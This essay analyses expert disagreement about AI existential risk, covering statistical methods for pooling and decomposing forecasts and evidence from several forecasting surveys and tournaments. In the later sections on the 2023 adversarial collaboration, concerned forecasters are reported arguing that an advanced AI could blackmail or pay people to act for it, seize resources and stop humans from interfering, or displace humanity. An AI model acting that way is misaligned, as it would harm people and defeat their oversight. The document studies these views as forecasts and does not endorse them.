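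The engineer Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, gives similar advice based on years of interviewing climate scientists. If experts use very different models of the science, their combined distribution may not represent any expert's judgement. His warning is strongest for combined forecasts that feed into a non-linear model, where the average input doesn't produce the average result. AGI dates are a good example. Suppose half a panel expects AGI in 2035, the other half expects it in 2120, and a safety programme will be ready in 2050. The average date, about 2077, seems to leave 27 years to spare, but half the panel expects AGI 15 years before the programme is ready.

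The usual reply is that somebody has to decide. Titus and Narayanan point out that an engineer who builds a sea wall to a certain height has implicitly put a probability on higher floods. If the analyst doesn't combine the experts' estimates, the engineer has to do it herself, knowing less about the experts than the analyst did. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, accepts that officials would like a single figure but denies that they commonly need one, and says they shouldn't "hide behind some mathematical procedure that masks important disagreements".

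Both sides can get much of what they want if the analyst works out how much trust in one camp would change the decision. Take the doubters who put the overall risk at 0.1% and the expecters who put it at 18%. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost if the risk is above 1%. If *w* is the official's probability that the expecters are right, she should pay when

0.1% + *w* × 17.9% > 1%

which holds when *w* is above about 5%. She doesn't need to decide how credible the expecters are, only whether she is at least 95% sure that they are wrong. For a more expensive precaution that pays only above 10%, *w* would have to exceed 55%, and then the disagreement really does matter. This calculation never uses the head count, so it meets Keith's objection, although it still treats one of the two camps as exactly right.

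### Spread within each step instead of between people

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* separates each person's beliefs, which a mixture of people would keep together. Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires several things to happen in turn. He asked people interested in AI risk only about the steps after AGI is invented, such as whether aligned AI would be much harder to build and whether a misaligned system could disempower humanity, so his figures are conditional on AGI. He got 42 responses, 14 from people who considered themselves at least marginally expert.

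Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 imaginary forecasts by drawing one answer at random for each step, so a single forecast could combine answers from different respondents. About half of these forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were at 50% or more. One very low answer makes the whole product tiny, and high answers elsewhere can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 100%. The geometric mean of the 5,000 forecasts was about 1.6%, which Bates presents as the best estimate of the risk.

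The simulated forecasts are skewed, but the skew doesn't reduce the probability of catastrophe. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the forecasts still average about 18.7%. The drop to 1.6% comes from summarising them with a geometric mean. Suppose a coin toss decides whether we live in a world with a 0.1% risk or one with a 37% risk. Before seeing the result, a person should bet as if the risk were 18.6%, although the geometric mean is 1.9%. A commenter on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, also questions using a geometric mean to summarise a range of possible worlds. Bates accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and prefers to say that we more likely than not live in a world with a risk below 3%.

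That claim depends on whether the steps are independent. Suppose a question has two steps, and half the panel gives 10% for each while the other half gives 90% for each. Each person's overall risk is then either 1% or 81%, with a mean of 41%. Drawing the answer to each step independently produces 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, with a mean of 25%, even though nobody on the panel believes the risk is 9%. Bates acknowledges that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Correlation changes the average risk and the share of low-risk worlds, but not his headline number. That number is the geometric mean, which is 9% in both versions of the example because it depends only on the answers to each step and not on who gave them.

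His survey provides slight evidence of such correlation. When he asked directly for the risk given AGI, the average answer was 23.2%, higher than the 18.7% from multiplying the steps. We would expect this gap if people who gave high answers to one step tended to give high answers to the others, but the respondents may also just have been inconsistent.

Bates also changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, so someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who wrote 100%. A larger limitation is that every version of his chain assumed that a single AGI decides the outcome. Merging some steps to leave four barely changed the geometric mean, but it kept this assumption. If people contain one AGI and a competitor builds another the next year, they have to contain that one too. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of AI risk more generally, and argues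 that for someone with no reason to favour any answer, the relations between the steps make the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

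## Splitting the disagreement: the chance of AGI or the danger of it

Two experts who give different overall risk estimates may disagree about whether AGI will arrive, how dangerous it would be, or both. News of faster AI progress should bring them closer if they disagree mainly about whether AGI will arrive, but it may do little if they disagree about whether people could control it. An analyst who has each expert's answers to both questions can estimate how much each disagreement contributes to the gap between their estimates, though different methods give different results.

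### One doubter and one expecter

One doubter on the panel of five gives AGI a 5% chance and puts the risk at 2% if it arrives, while one expecter gives AGI a 90% chance and puts the risk at 20% if it arrives. Their estimates of the overall risk are therefore 0.1% and 18%.

The expecter's overall risk is 180 times the doubter's. She thinks AGI is 18 times as likely and 10 times as dangerous, and 18 × 10 = 180. Logarithms turn this product into a sum:

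ln 180 = ln 18 + ln 10

5.19 = 2.89 + 2.30

On this measure, the chance of AGI accounts for 2.89/5.19, or 56%, of the gap, and its danger accounts for 44%.

An analyst may prefer to explain the gap in percentage points, which is 17.9. The table gives the overall risk for each combination of their views.

| | Risk of 2% if AGI arrives | Risk of 20% if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of AGI | 0.1% | 1% |
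| 90% chance of AGI | 1.8% | 18% |

If the doubter first adopts the expecter's estimate of the chance of AGI, her estimate of the overall risk rises by 1.7 points, to 1.8%. Adopting the expecter's view of the danger then adds another 16.2 points. In that order, the disagreement about the chance of AGI accounts for less than a tenth of the gap. If she changes her view of the danger first, her overall estimate rises by only 0.9 points, and changing her estimate of the chance of AGI then adds 17 points, or 95% of the gap.

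There is no reason to prefer either order, so the usual solution is to average the two results. That attributes 9.35 points to the chance of AGI and 8.55 to the danger, or 52% and 48%. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a split of this kind in 1955 for comparing rates between populations. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, averages over every possible order, so it gives the same answer for two factors and also works for more.

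The even split hides how little the doubter's risk estimate rises if she changes only one belief. Adopting the other side's view on the chance of AGI adds 1.7 points, and adopting its view on the danger adds 0.9. The other 15.3 points appear only if she changes both beliefs. Averaging assigns half of them to each belief, but that is just a convention. Someone who wants to persuade her will learn more from the table, which shows that convincing her AGI is coming would still leave her risk estimate at 1.8%.

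The example so far assumes that there is no risk without AGI. If both people instead put that risk at 0.2%, their overall risks become 0.29% and 18.02%. The ratio between them drops from 180 to 62, which is no longer the product of 18 and 10, so the logarithms of those two factors no longer sum to the logarithm of the ratio. The averaged split still attributes 52% of the difference in overall risk to the disagreement about the chance of AGI. The logarithmic split also fails when someone answers 0%, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

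### Splitting the variance of a whole panel

With more than two people, statisticians usually split the *variance*, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we pick one of the five panellists at random and use her probabilities to simulate whether AGI arrives and whether a catastrophe follows. Let Y be 1 if there is a catastrophe and 0 if there isn't. The chance of a catastrophe is the panel's mean of 7.26%, so the variance of Y is 0.0726 × 0.9274, or about 0.067.

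The *law of total variance* divides this into parts. For any other quantity X,

V[Y] = E[V[Y | X]] + V[E[Y | X]]

where E means an average and V a variance. The first term is the variance that remains, on average, once we know X. The second is the variance of the average of Y as X changes.

The proof starts from the definition V[Y] = E[Y²] − E[Y]². For a given X, the average of Y² is V[Y | X] + E[Y | X]². Averaging this over X gives E[Y²], and subtracting E[Y]² leaves the two terms, E[V[Y | X]] and V[E[Y | X]].

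Karger and colleagues used the law three times in their study of AI's economic effects. Let R be 1 if the condition holds (here, that AGI arrives) and 0 if it doesn't, and let I be the person picked.

1. Split the total by scenario: V[Y] = E[V[Y | R]] + V[E[Y | R]].
2. Split the variance within each scenario by person: V[Y | R] = E[V[Y | R, I] | R] + V[E[Y | R, I] | R].
3. Split the variance between scenarios by person. With m(R) for the pooled average E[Y | R], this is V[m(R)] = E[V[m(R) | I]] + V[E[m(R) | I]].

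Putting the pieces together gives

V[Y] = E[V[Y | R, I]] + E[V[E[Y | R, I] | R]] + E[V[m(R) | I]] + V[E[m(R) | I]]

In order, these are people's own uncertainty within a scenario, their disagreement within a scenario, their own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and their disagreement about which scenario will happen. With two scenarios, the last two terms simplify. If *p* is a person's probability of AGI, and m₁ and m₀ are the pooled averages with and without AGI, they become

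mean(*p*(1 − *p*)) × (m₁ − m₀)² and var(*p*) × (m₁ − m₀)²

For the panel of five, m₁ is the familiar 18.6% and m₀ is zero.

| Part | Share of the panel's variance |
|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about catastrophe, given whether AGI arrives | 86.4% |
| Disagreement about the danger | 1.3% |
| Own uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive | 8.9% |

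If we count only the two disagreements, the chance of AGI takes 87% and the danger 13%.

### Why the three answers differ

The panellists' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten, but this disagreement adds almost nothing to the variance. The formula weights people by their belief in AGI, which again gives the three doubters only 1/13 of the weight, so the weighted estimates nearly agree on 20%. The formula then measures the disagreement about AGI using a pooled danger of 18.6%. This is close to the expecters' own figure, so whether AGI arrives makes a large difference to the risk.

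The result therefore depends on which views each group combines. If the doubters put the danger at 20% and the expecters put it at 2%, the spread of answers to each question would stay the same, but the share of the disagreement due to the chance of AGI would fall from 87% to 18%.

The two disagreement terms also don't add up to the panel's disagreement about overall risk. Together they make up 10.3% of the total variance, while the variance of the five overall answers equals 11.4% of it. The formula weights disagreement about AGI by the pooled estimate of the danger rather than each person's own estimate.

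| Method | Due to the chance of AGI | Due to the danger | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithms | 56% | 44% | Explaining why one person's risk is many times another's |
| Average over both orders | 52% | 48% | Explaining a gap in percentage points, including any risk without AGI |
| Variance, disagreement only | 87% | 13% | Describing what makes a pooled forecast uncertain |

Either two-person method is a better guide than the variance to an argument between doubters and expecters, because both methods give the doubters' view of the danger as much weight as the expecters'. The variance suits someone who plans to act on the panel's average and wants to know what explains the spread in its answers.

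An accurate share of variance can also be very misleading when an event is rare, because it makes large disagreements look tiny. If half of a panel puts a risk at 0.1% and the other half puts it at 1%, their tenfold disagreement makes up less than 0.4% of the variance. The rest comes from not knowing whether the event will happen.

Other measures of uncertainty can be split in a similar way. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement* (2024) proves that, for a flexible class of scoring rules, the uncertainty of a pooled forecast equals the average uncertainty of the individual forecasts plus the disagreement among them. Variance is the special case for squared errors, which give the largest differences the most weight.

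### A survey designed to separate the two

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether experts disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The AI experts were 27 people from companies that build or apply leading AI models and 25 from think tanks and similar organisations.

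The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey, and 26 of those turned out not to meet the criteria for their group. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent, which hardly changed the main results. Reweighting can't correct the bias that would result if people with unusual views on AI were more willing to take an eight-hour survey.

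Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can handle almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, automated researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. The descriptions cover only what AI can do. According to the instructions, regulation or slow adoption might keep people from using it.

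Respondents gave scenario probabilities and forecasts for 2030 and 2050. For five of the outcomes, they also gave a range, with a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below the low value and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. The researchers asked for these ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, and fitted curves to each person's answers.

The researchers had no ranges for slow and moderate progress, so they merged the two. They treated each person's overall forecast as a mixture of rapid progress and everything else, and subtracted the rapid part to get the mean and variance of the rest. Some people's overall ranges were so narrow that this gave a negative variance. For this reason, even after the earlier coherence checks, the researchers had to drop 7% of economists, 22% of AI experts and 38% of the public from the analysis of growth in 2030.

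Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. For both forecasters, the growth forecast has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.9 percentage points with rapid progress and 0.6 without it.

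The pooled chance of rapid progress is 25%. A gave it four times the probability that B did, so her forecast gets 80% of the weight in that scenario. The pooled growth rate is then 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6%, or 7.6%. Without rapid progress, it is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 2.4%, or 2.24%. The difference is 5.36 percentage points.

| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² | 0.47 | 8% |
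| Disagreement within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 | 0.19 | 3% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario | 0.165 × 5.36² | 4.74 | 78% |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 0.0225 × 5.36² | 0.65 | 11% |

Differences between scenarios account for 89% of the variance. Of the variance due to disagreement, 77% is about AI progress. So the method can detect when people disagree mainly about AI progress.

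### What the real forecasts showed

The real respondents were very different from A and B. The table shows the four parts for some of the groups and outcomes. "Labour force" means the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

| Group and outcome | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about which scenario | Disagreement about which scenario |
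|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth in 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth in 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, labour force in 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, growth in 2030 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, labour force in 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Superforecasters, growth in 2030 | 83.1% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
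| General public, growth in 2030 | 75.5% | 17.5% | 6.3% | 0.8% |

For every group, outcome and year, disagreement within scenarios was at least about twenty times as large as disagreement about which scenario would happen. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI and much less about whether it will arrive.

Most of the variance, however, comes from individual economists' uncertainty about growth, not from disagreement between them. They were so unsure that learning the scenario would barely help. Finding out that progress would be slow or moderate would lower the standard deviation of their pooled forecast for 2030 only from 1.49 to 1.36 points, and finding out that progress would be rapid would raise it to 1.98.

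The economists' written reasons fit the conclusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Karger and colleagues' study, some pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected shortages of power and chips, or an ageing population, to hold back growth. Someone could hold any of these views regardless of how capable they expect AI to be in 2030.

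In a second survey, LEAP's shortened version from February 2026, 54 economists gave rapid progress a median chance of 20%, twice the figure in the main study. Yet the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys. The comparison is loose because different people answered at different times, but it is another hint that beliefs about AI progress can differ widely without a visible difference in expected growth.

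### The opposing view

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published forecasts, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, and lists the assumptions behind them. Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", a claim that Karger and colleagues quote and set out to test.

The two ends of his list do describe very different technologies. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who arrived at the 0.07, assumed AI can affect 20% of tasks in the US and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks, with labour savings of about 27% on each. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got growth of about 18% a year by assuming machines will be able to do all work within 20 years. If Acemoglu accepted that assumption, he might forecast growth much closer to theirs.

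But the list also contains large disagreements about the economics. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula, read the evidence on each of its parts differently, and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times his figure. Neither forecast depends on AI being able to do everything. A model from Epoch AI, also on the list, predicts 12% growth once AI has automated 40% of tasks. The median economist in the survey expected only 3.5% growth in 2050 under a rapid-progress scenario in which AI could outdo people at most tasks by 2030. Part of that difference comes from the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for, which many economists doubt will close quickly.

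Cunningham's list also covers models, which don't always match their authors' beliefs. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, has said that he doesn't personally predict the 30% growth it can produce. Cunningham may well be right about why published forecasts are so far apart, and the survey may be right about what divides a typical group of economists. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may have missed the people with the most extreme views about rapid progress, who are at the top of Cunningham's list.

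### Is the disagreement really about highly capable AI?

The phrase "highly capable AI" is stronger than the numbers justify, because most of the disagreement within scenarios is about the economy in worlds where AI progress is not rapid. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, 10.5 of the 16.1 percentage points of disagreement within scenarios come from the slow and moderate scenarios, and 5.6 come from the rapid one. For AI experts' forecasts of the labour force in 2050, 51.6 points come from the slow and moderate scenarios and 10.2 from the rapid one.

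This is partly because people thought those worlds much more likely. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability, but it accounted for a third of their disagreement about growth in 2030, so they disagreed more about it than about the others. If we count only the rapid scenario, the margin is smaller, but disagreement about its effects is still at least four times as large as disagreement about its arrival, for every group and outcome.

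Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also hid some disagreement about AI progress. Economists disagreed far more about the chance of slow progress than of rapid progress. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 17% to 60% for slow progress and from 7% to 20% for rapid progress. When one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the formula counts this as disagreement about effects. But the median growth forecasts for 2030 in those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, so a rough calculation suggests that correcting this would move less than 2% of the variance from effects to AI progress.

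The dates are a more serious problem, because "growth in 2030" is the average for 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. AI that first appears in 2030 can't have raised growth in earlier years, so respondents could reasonably expect the scenario to make little difference to that average, even if they thought it would transform the economy soon afterwards.

The forecasts for 2050 have the opposite flaw, because the scenarios don't specify how AI progresses between 2030 and 2050. Suppose two AI experts both imagine moderate progress by 2030, but one expects AGI in 2035 and the other in 2090. They will probably give very different forecasts for the labour force in 2050. The formula counts this as disagreement about AI's effects, even if the experts disagree only about when AGI will arrive.

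This could explain much of the 51.6% for AI experts. Their disagreement about the labour force in the slow and moderate scenarios, measured as variance, grows about eighteenfold between 2030 and 2050. This growth isn't proof, since people disagree more about the distant future for many reasons. A survey could separate the explanations by describing what AI can do in 2050 and asking about the labour force in the same year.

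Two people may also read the same scenario and picture different machines. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. That is somewhat reassuring about 2030, but respondents may still have imagined different things for the two decades after it.

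### From growth rates to catastrophe

The formula shows when a result about growth would also hold for AGI risk. Disagreement about which scenario will happen contributes var(*p*) × (m₁ − m₀)². This term is small if people give similar probabilities or if the scenario makes little difference to the forecast. Both were true of economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. The published shares imply that their probabilities of rapid progress had a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, and that rapid progress raised the pooled growth forecast by about one percentage point.

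People disagree far more about whether AGI will arrive this century than these economists did about rapid progress by 2030. In the panel of five, the standard deviation of *p* is 42 points, so its variance is about 25 times the economists'. If the economists had been that divided, their disagreement about AI progress would have made up roughly 7% of the variance in growth forecasts, with all else unchanged. That is still less than half of the 16.1%, so the conclusion about growth doesn't depend on nearly all of them thinking rapid progress unlikely.

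Catastrophe may differ from economic growth because AGI could change the risk by much more, relative to its usual range, than it changes growth. An economy can grow by 2% or 4% with or without advanced AI, and people's forecasts for the two cases overlap heavily. But someone may see almost no chance of human extinction without AGI and a substantial chance with it. In the panel of five, the pooled risk rises from zero without AGI to 18.6% with it, and most of the disagreement is about AGI's arrival. The economists' 16.1% and 0.3% are not evidence about what divides experts on extinction.

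Disagreement about the danger also accounts for more of the gap as AGI becomes more plausible. If the doubter raised her probability of AGI from 5% to 80% but still put the danger at 2%, her overall risk would be 1.6%. The expecter's 18% would then be 11.25 times as high, and on a logarithmic scale 95% of the gap would come from their different estimates of the danger. If people all consider AGI nearly certain, they can disagree about the overall risk only if they disagree about what AGI would do.

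### How much of the spread is disagreement at all?

LEAP provides a simpler split, between each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. For questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues asked each person for 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. They fitted a curve to each person's three forecasts, averaged the curves into a *pooled distribution*, and applied the law of total variance once. Across all such questions in the first three waves, experts' own uncertainty explained 49% of the variance and disagreement explained 51%.

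Experts forecast what share of American working hours generative AI will assist. The median forecast for 2030 was 18%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Its standard deviation was 5.7 points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. Disagreement between experts made up the rest, so it grew faster than their uncertainty. In forecasts of what share of new drugs' sales will come from drugs discovered with AI, disagreement already made up 59% of the variance for 2027.

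Disagreement was much smaller, about 16%, in the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. Growth has a long record that most forecasters start from, and the survey displayed it prominently. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied on it too heavily. AI-discovered drugs have no such record, so two experts can start from very different estimates.

The two studies also measured uncertainty differently. Murphy and colleagues asked only about the middle half of each person's range and estimated the rest from a fitted curve, which they say may be less reliable at the extremes. Because variance gives extreme values the most weight, a different curve could noticeably change the 49% and 51%, so both figures are best read as "about half."

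The split helps readers judge what might narrow the range of forecasts. Experts may be able to reduce their disagreement by comparing reasons, while each expert's own uncertainty will mostly remain until there is new evidence. But the 51% combines disagreement about what AI will be able to do with disagreement about how quickly people will use it. Separating the two requires conditional forecasts, or questions about which future events would change each expert's mind.

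## What divides concerned and sceptical forecasters: tournament evidence

The Forecasting Research Institute collected some of these forecasts in two studies. In 2022 it held a tournament in which forecasters and experts tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. In 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them which future events would change their minds.

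### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on various threats, including AI. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts and revised them in teams. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the organisers also gave prizes for good written explanations.

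The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. The experts' figure was 7.9 times as high for extinction and 5.6 times as high for catastrophe. On a logarithmic scale, the gap over catastrophe was 84% as large as the gap over extinction. The two groups disagreed much less about the chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone.

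Neither group persuaded the other much. On one question, participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. During the tournament, the standard deviation of their dates fell by 42% among superforecasters and roughly tripled among experts. A few experts moving to very distant dates could have caused much of that increase, but discussion clearly didn't bring the experts' forecasts closer together.

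### How much of the gap could doubt about AGI explain?

If there is no risk without AGI, the share of the gap over extinction that the logarithmic split attributes to the chance of AGI is

ln(*p*ₑ / *p*ₛ) / ln 7.9

where *p*ₑ is the experts' probability of AGI and *p*ₛ is the superforecasters'. This share is largest if the experts are certain that AGI will arrive, which gives an upper limit for any value of *p*ₛ.

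| Superforecasters' chance of AGI | Most of the gap it could explain |
|---|---|
| 13% | about all |
| 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 90% | 5% |

Superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. But AGI could arrive decades later and still cause extinction by 2100, so their doubt about 2030 doesn't explain a low estimate of extinction risk for the century.

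Superforecasters in the tournament put the risk more than four times as high if AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070 as they did unconditionally, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. By the law of total probability, a forecaster whose estimates differ by that much must give AGI or transformative AI less than a 25% chance of arriving by 2070. This assumes that both estimates concern the same outcome, and even then medians don't have to obey the rule. Still, the typical superforecaster probably doubted that AGI would arrive by 2070.

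That doubt could explain much of the gap, depending on what probability the experts would have given to AGI by 2070. If they were almost certain of it, assuming AGI by then would barely change their 3% estimate, and the superforecasters' conditional estimate would be much closer to theirs. If the experts also had serious doubts, their conditional estimate could be well above 3%, and most of the gap could remain. To tell which is the case, an analyst would need both groups' conditional estimates for the same outcome, and ideally each person's answers.

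### Eleven against eleven

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited people for the follow-up study based on their views on risk, which made the gap much wider. They ran the study in April and May 2023 and reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them. Psychologists call this format an *adversarial collaboration* because opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

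The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. If AI permanently ruled a large, prosperous human population, that wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.

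Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for worrying about AI, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for events that would change their minds.

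The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the debate itself changed even fewer minds than the medians suggest. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one kept hers unchanged and one corrected a typing error.

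Beliefs often don't shift in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

The XPT's critics had suggested that superforecasters hadn't understood the case for worry. The follow-up makes this less likely. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as that side did. The sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might want more resources, and the concerned participants could explain why killing every human would be hard. However, people can repeat an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some on both sides still complained that the others had misunderstood them.

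### What tiny answers do to the average

Some XPT participants entered exactly zero for certain risks. Both zeros and answers close to zero can distort an average. The follow-up study published every participant's estimate of existential risk, so readers can see how much such answers distort the average.

At the start, nine sceptics gave answers between 0.05% and 3%. The other two gave 0.000001% (one in 100 million) and 0.0000001% (one in a billion). The participant who gave the smallest answer later explained that it was a typo for one in a million.

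| Sceptics' first answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven, as entered | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.023% |
| With the typing error corrected | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.043% |
| Without the two smallest answers | 0.20% | 0.66% | 0.28% |
| With the two smallest answers set to zero | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% |

Correcting one person's typing error nearly doubles the geometric mean. Leaving out two people raises it twelvefold and doubles the median, but setting their answers to zero leaves the median unchanged. An analyst who deletes extreme answers as mistakes therefore changes the median more than one who keeps them at any tiny value.

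The participant said the wrong entry was one in ten million, but the published figure of 0.0000001% is one in a billion. 0.0000001 would be one in ten million as a decimal, so someone may have confused decimals with percentages. A survey form could prevent this by showing the equivalent odds, such as "1 in 1,000,000", next to the percentage a respondent types.

Whether the sceptics became more worried during the project depends on the average used. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, their median rose slightly, and their geometric mean rose from 0.023% to 0.060%. The rise in the geometric mean comes entirely from the two people with the smallest first answers, who both ended at one in a million. Without their changes, the geometric mean would have fallen by about 8%.

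### Both sides expected powerful AI

Doubt about AGI does not explain the sceptics' low figures, because they gave it a high probability. The study defined *powerful AI* as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of economists. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

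At the end of the project, the concerned group's median risk was 167 times the sceptics'. In the logarithmic split, none of that ratio comes from the chance of powerful AI, because the sceptics thought powerful AI slightly more likely than the concerned group did. If there is no risk without powerful AI, the medians imply a risk conditional on powerful AI of about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics.

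The sceptics were more doubtful that powerful AI would be widely used. They gave a median chance of 20.4% that it would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, for reasons such as cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Subtracting these figures from each group's chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 leaves about a 70% chance of widely used powerful AI for the sceptics and 84% for the concerned group. That difference would still explain less than 4% of the gap between their risk estimates.

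The result is very different for a stronger condition, in which AI has displaced humans as the main force that determines the future and has at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median forecast was that this would happen by 2045, and the sceptics' was by 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

So these sceptics expect AGI under the first definition, but most would doubt it if "AGI" meant AI that dominates the world. None of the study's 37 key questions was conditional on AI displacing humans this century. If the sceptics had supposed that it would, they might have put the risk far above 0.13%, or they might have pictured a peaceful handover and barely changed their answers.

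The second possibility is real, because the question's wording leaves open whether displacement is bad. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether displacement includes cases where people follow the advice of AI that faithfully represents their interests, or gradually turn themselves into machines. Two participants could give dates centuries apart because they read the question differently.

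### Speed, goals and human resistance

The sceptics mostly thought the step from powerful AI to dangerous AI would take a long time. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks that would still need people, and slower progress in robotics than in reasoning. They also thought businesses would take years to adopt what laboratories invent. The concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up its own development, and that it wouldn't need robots if it could pay or blackmail people to act for it.

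The two groups expected very different speeds of economic change. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The sceptics' highest forecast was 11.2%, below the concerned group's lowest, 15%. People on both sides disagreed about whether such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would, eight thought it would lower the risk and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as a sign of very powerful AI, while others argued that an economy can grow that fast only if people have learned to control the AI behind it.

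They also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. The concerned group argued that most goals, pursued far enough, give an AI reasons to take resources from people and stop them from interfering. The sceptics accepted that an AI could develop such goals but saw no strong reason to think it would. The concerned group's median probability of powerful AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was roughly 0.02%. The medians were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%, for humans deliberately using AI to cause extinction, which doesn't depend on the AI's own goals.

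The two groups also disagreed about how hard it is to kill everyone. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the concerned forecasters' median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The medians differed by a factor of 32, compared with well over 100 for existential catastrophe. Much of the gap on existential catastrophe therefore comes from disagreement about whether people in remote places would survive and recover, but most of it, on a logarithmic scale, would remain if that question were settled.

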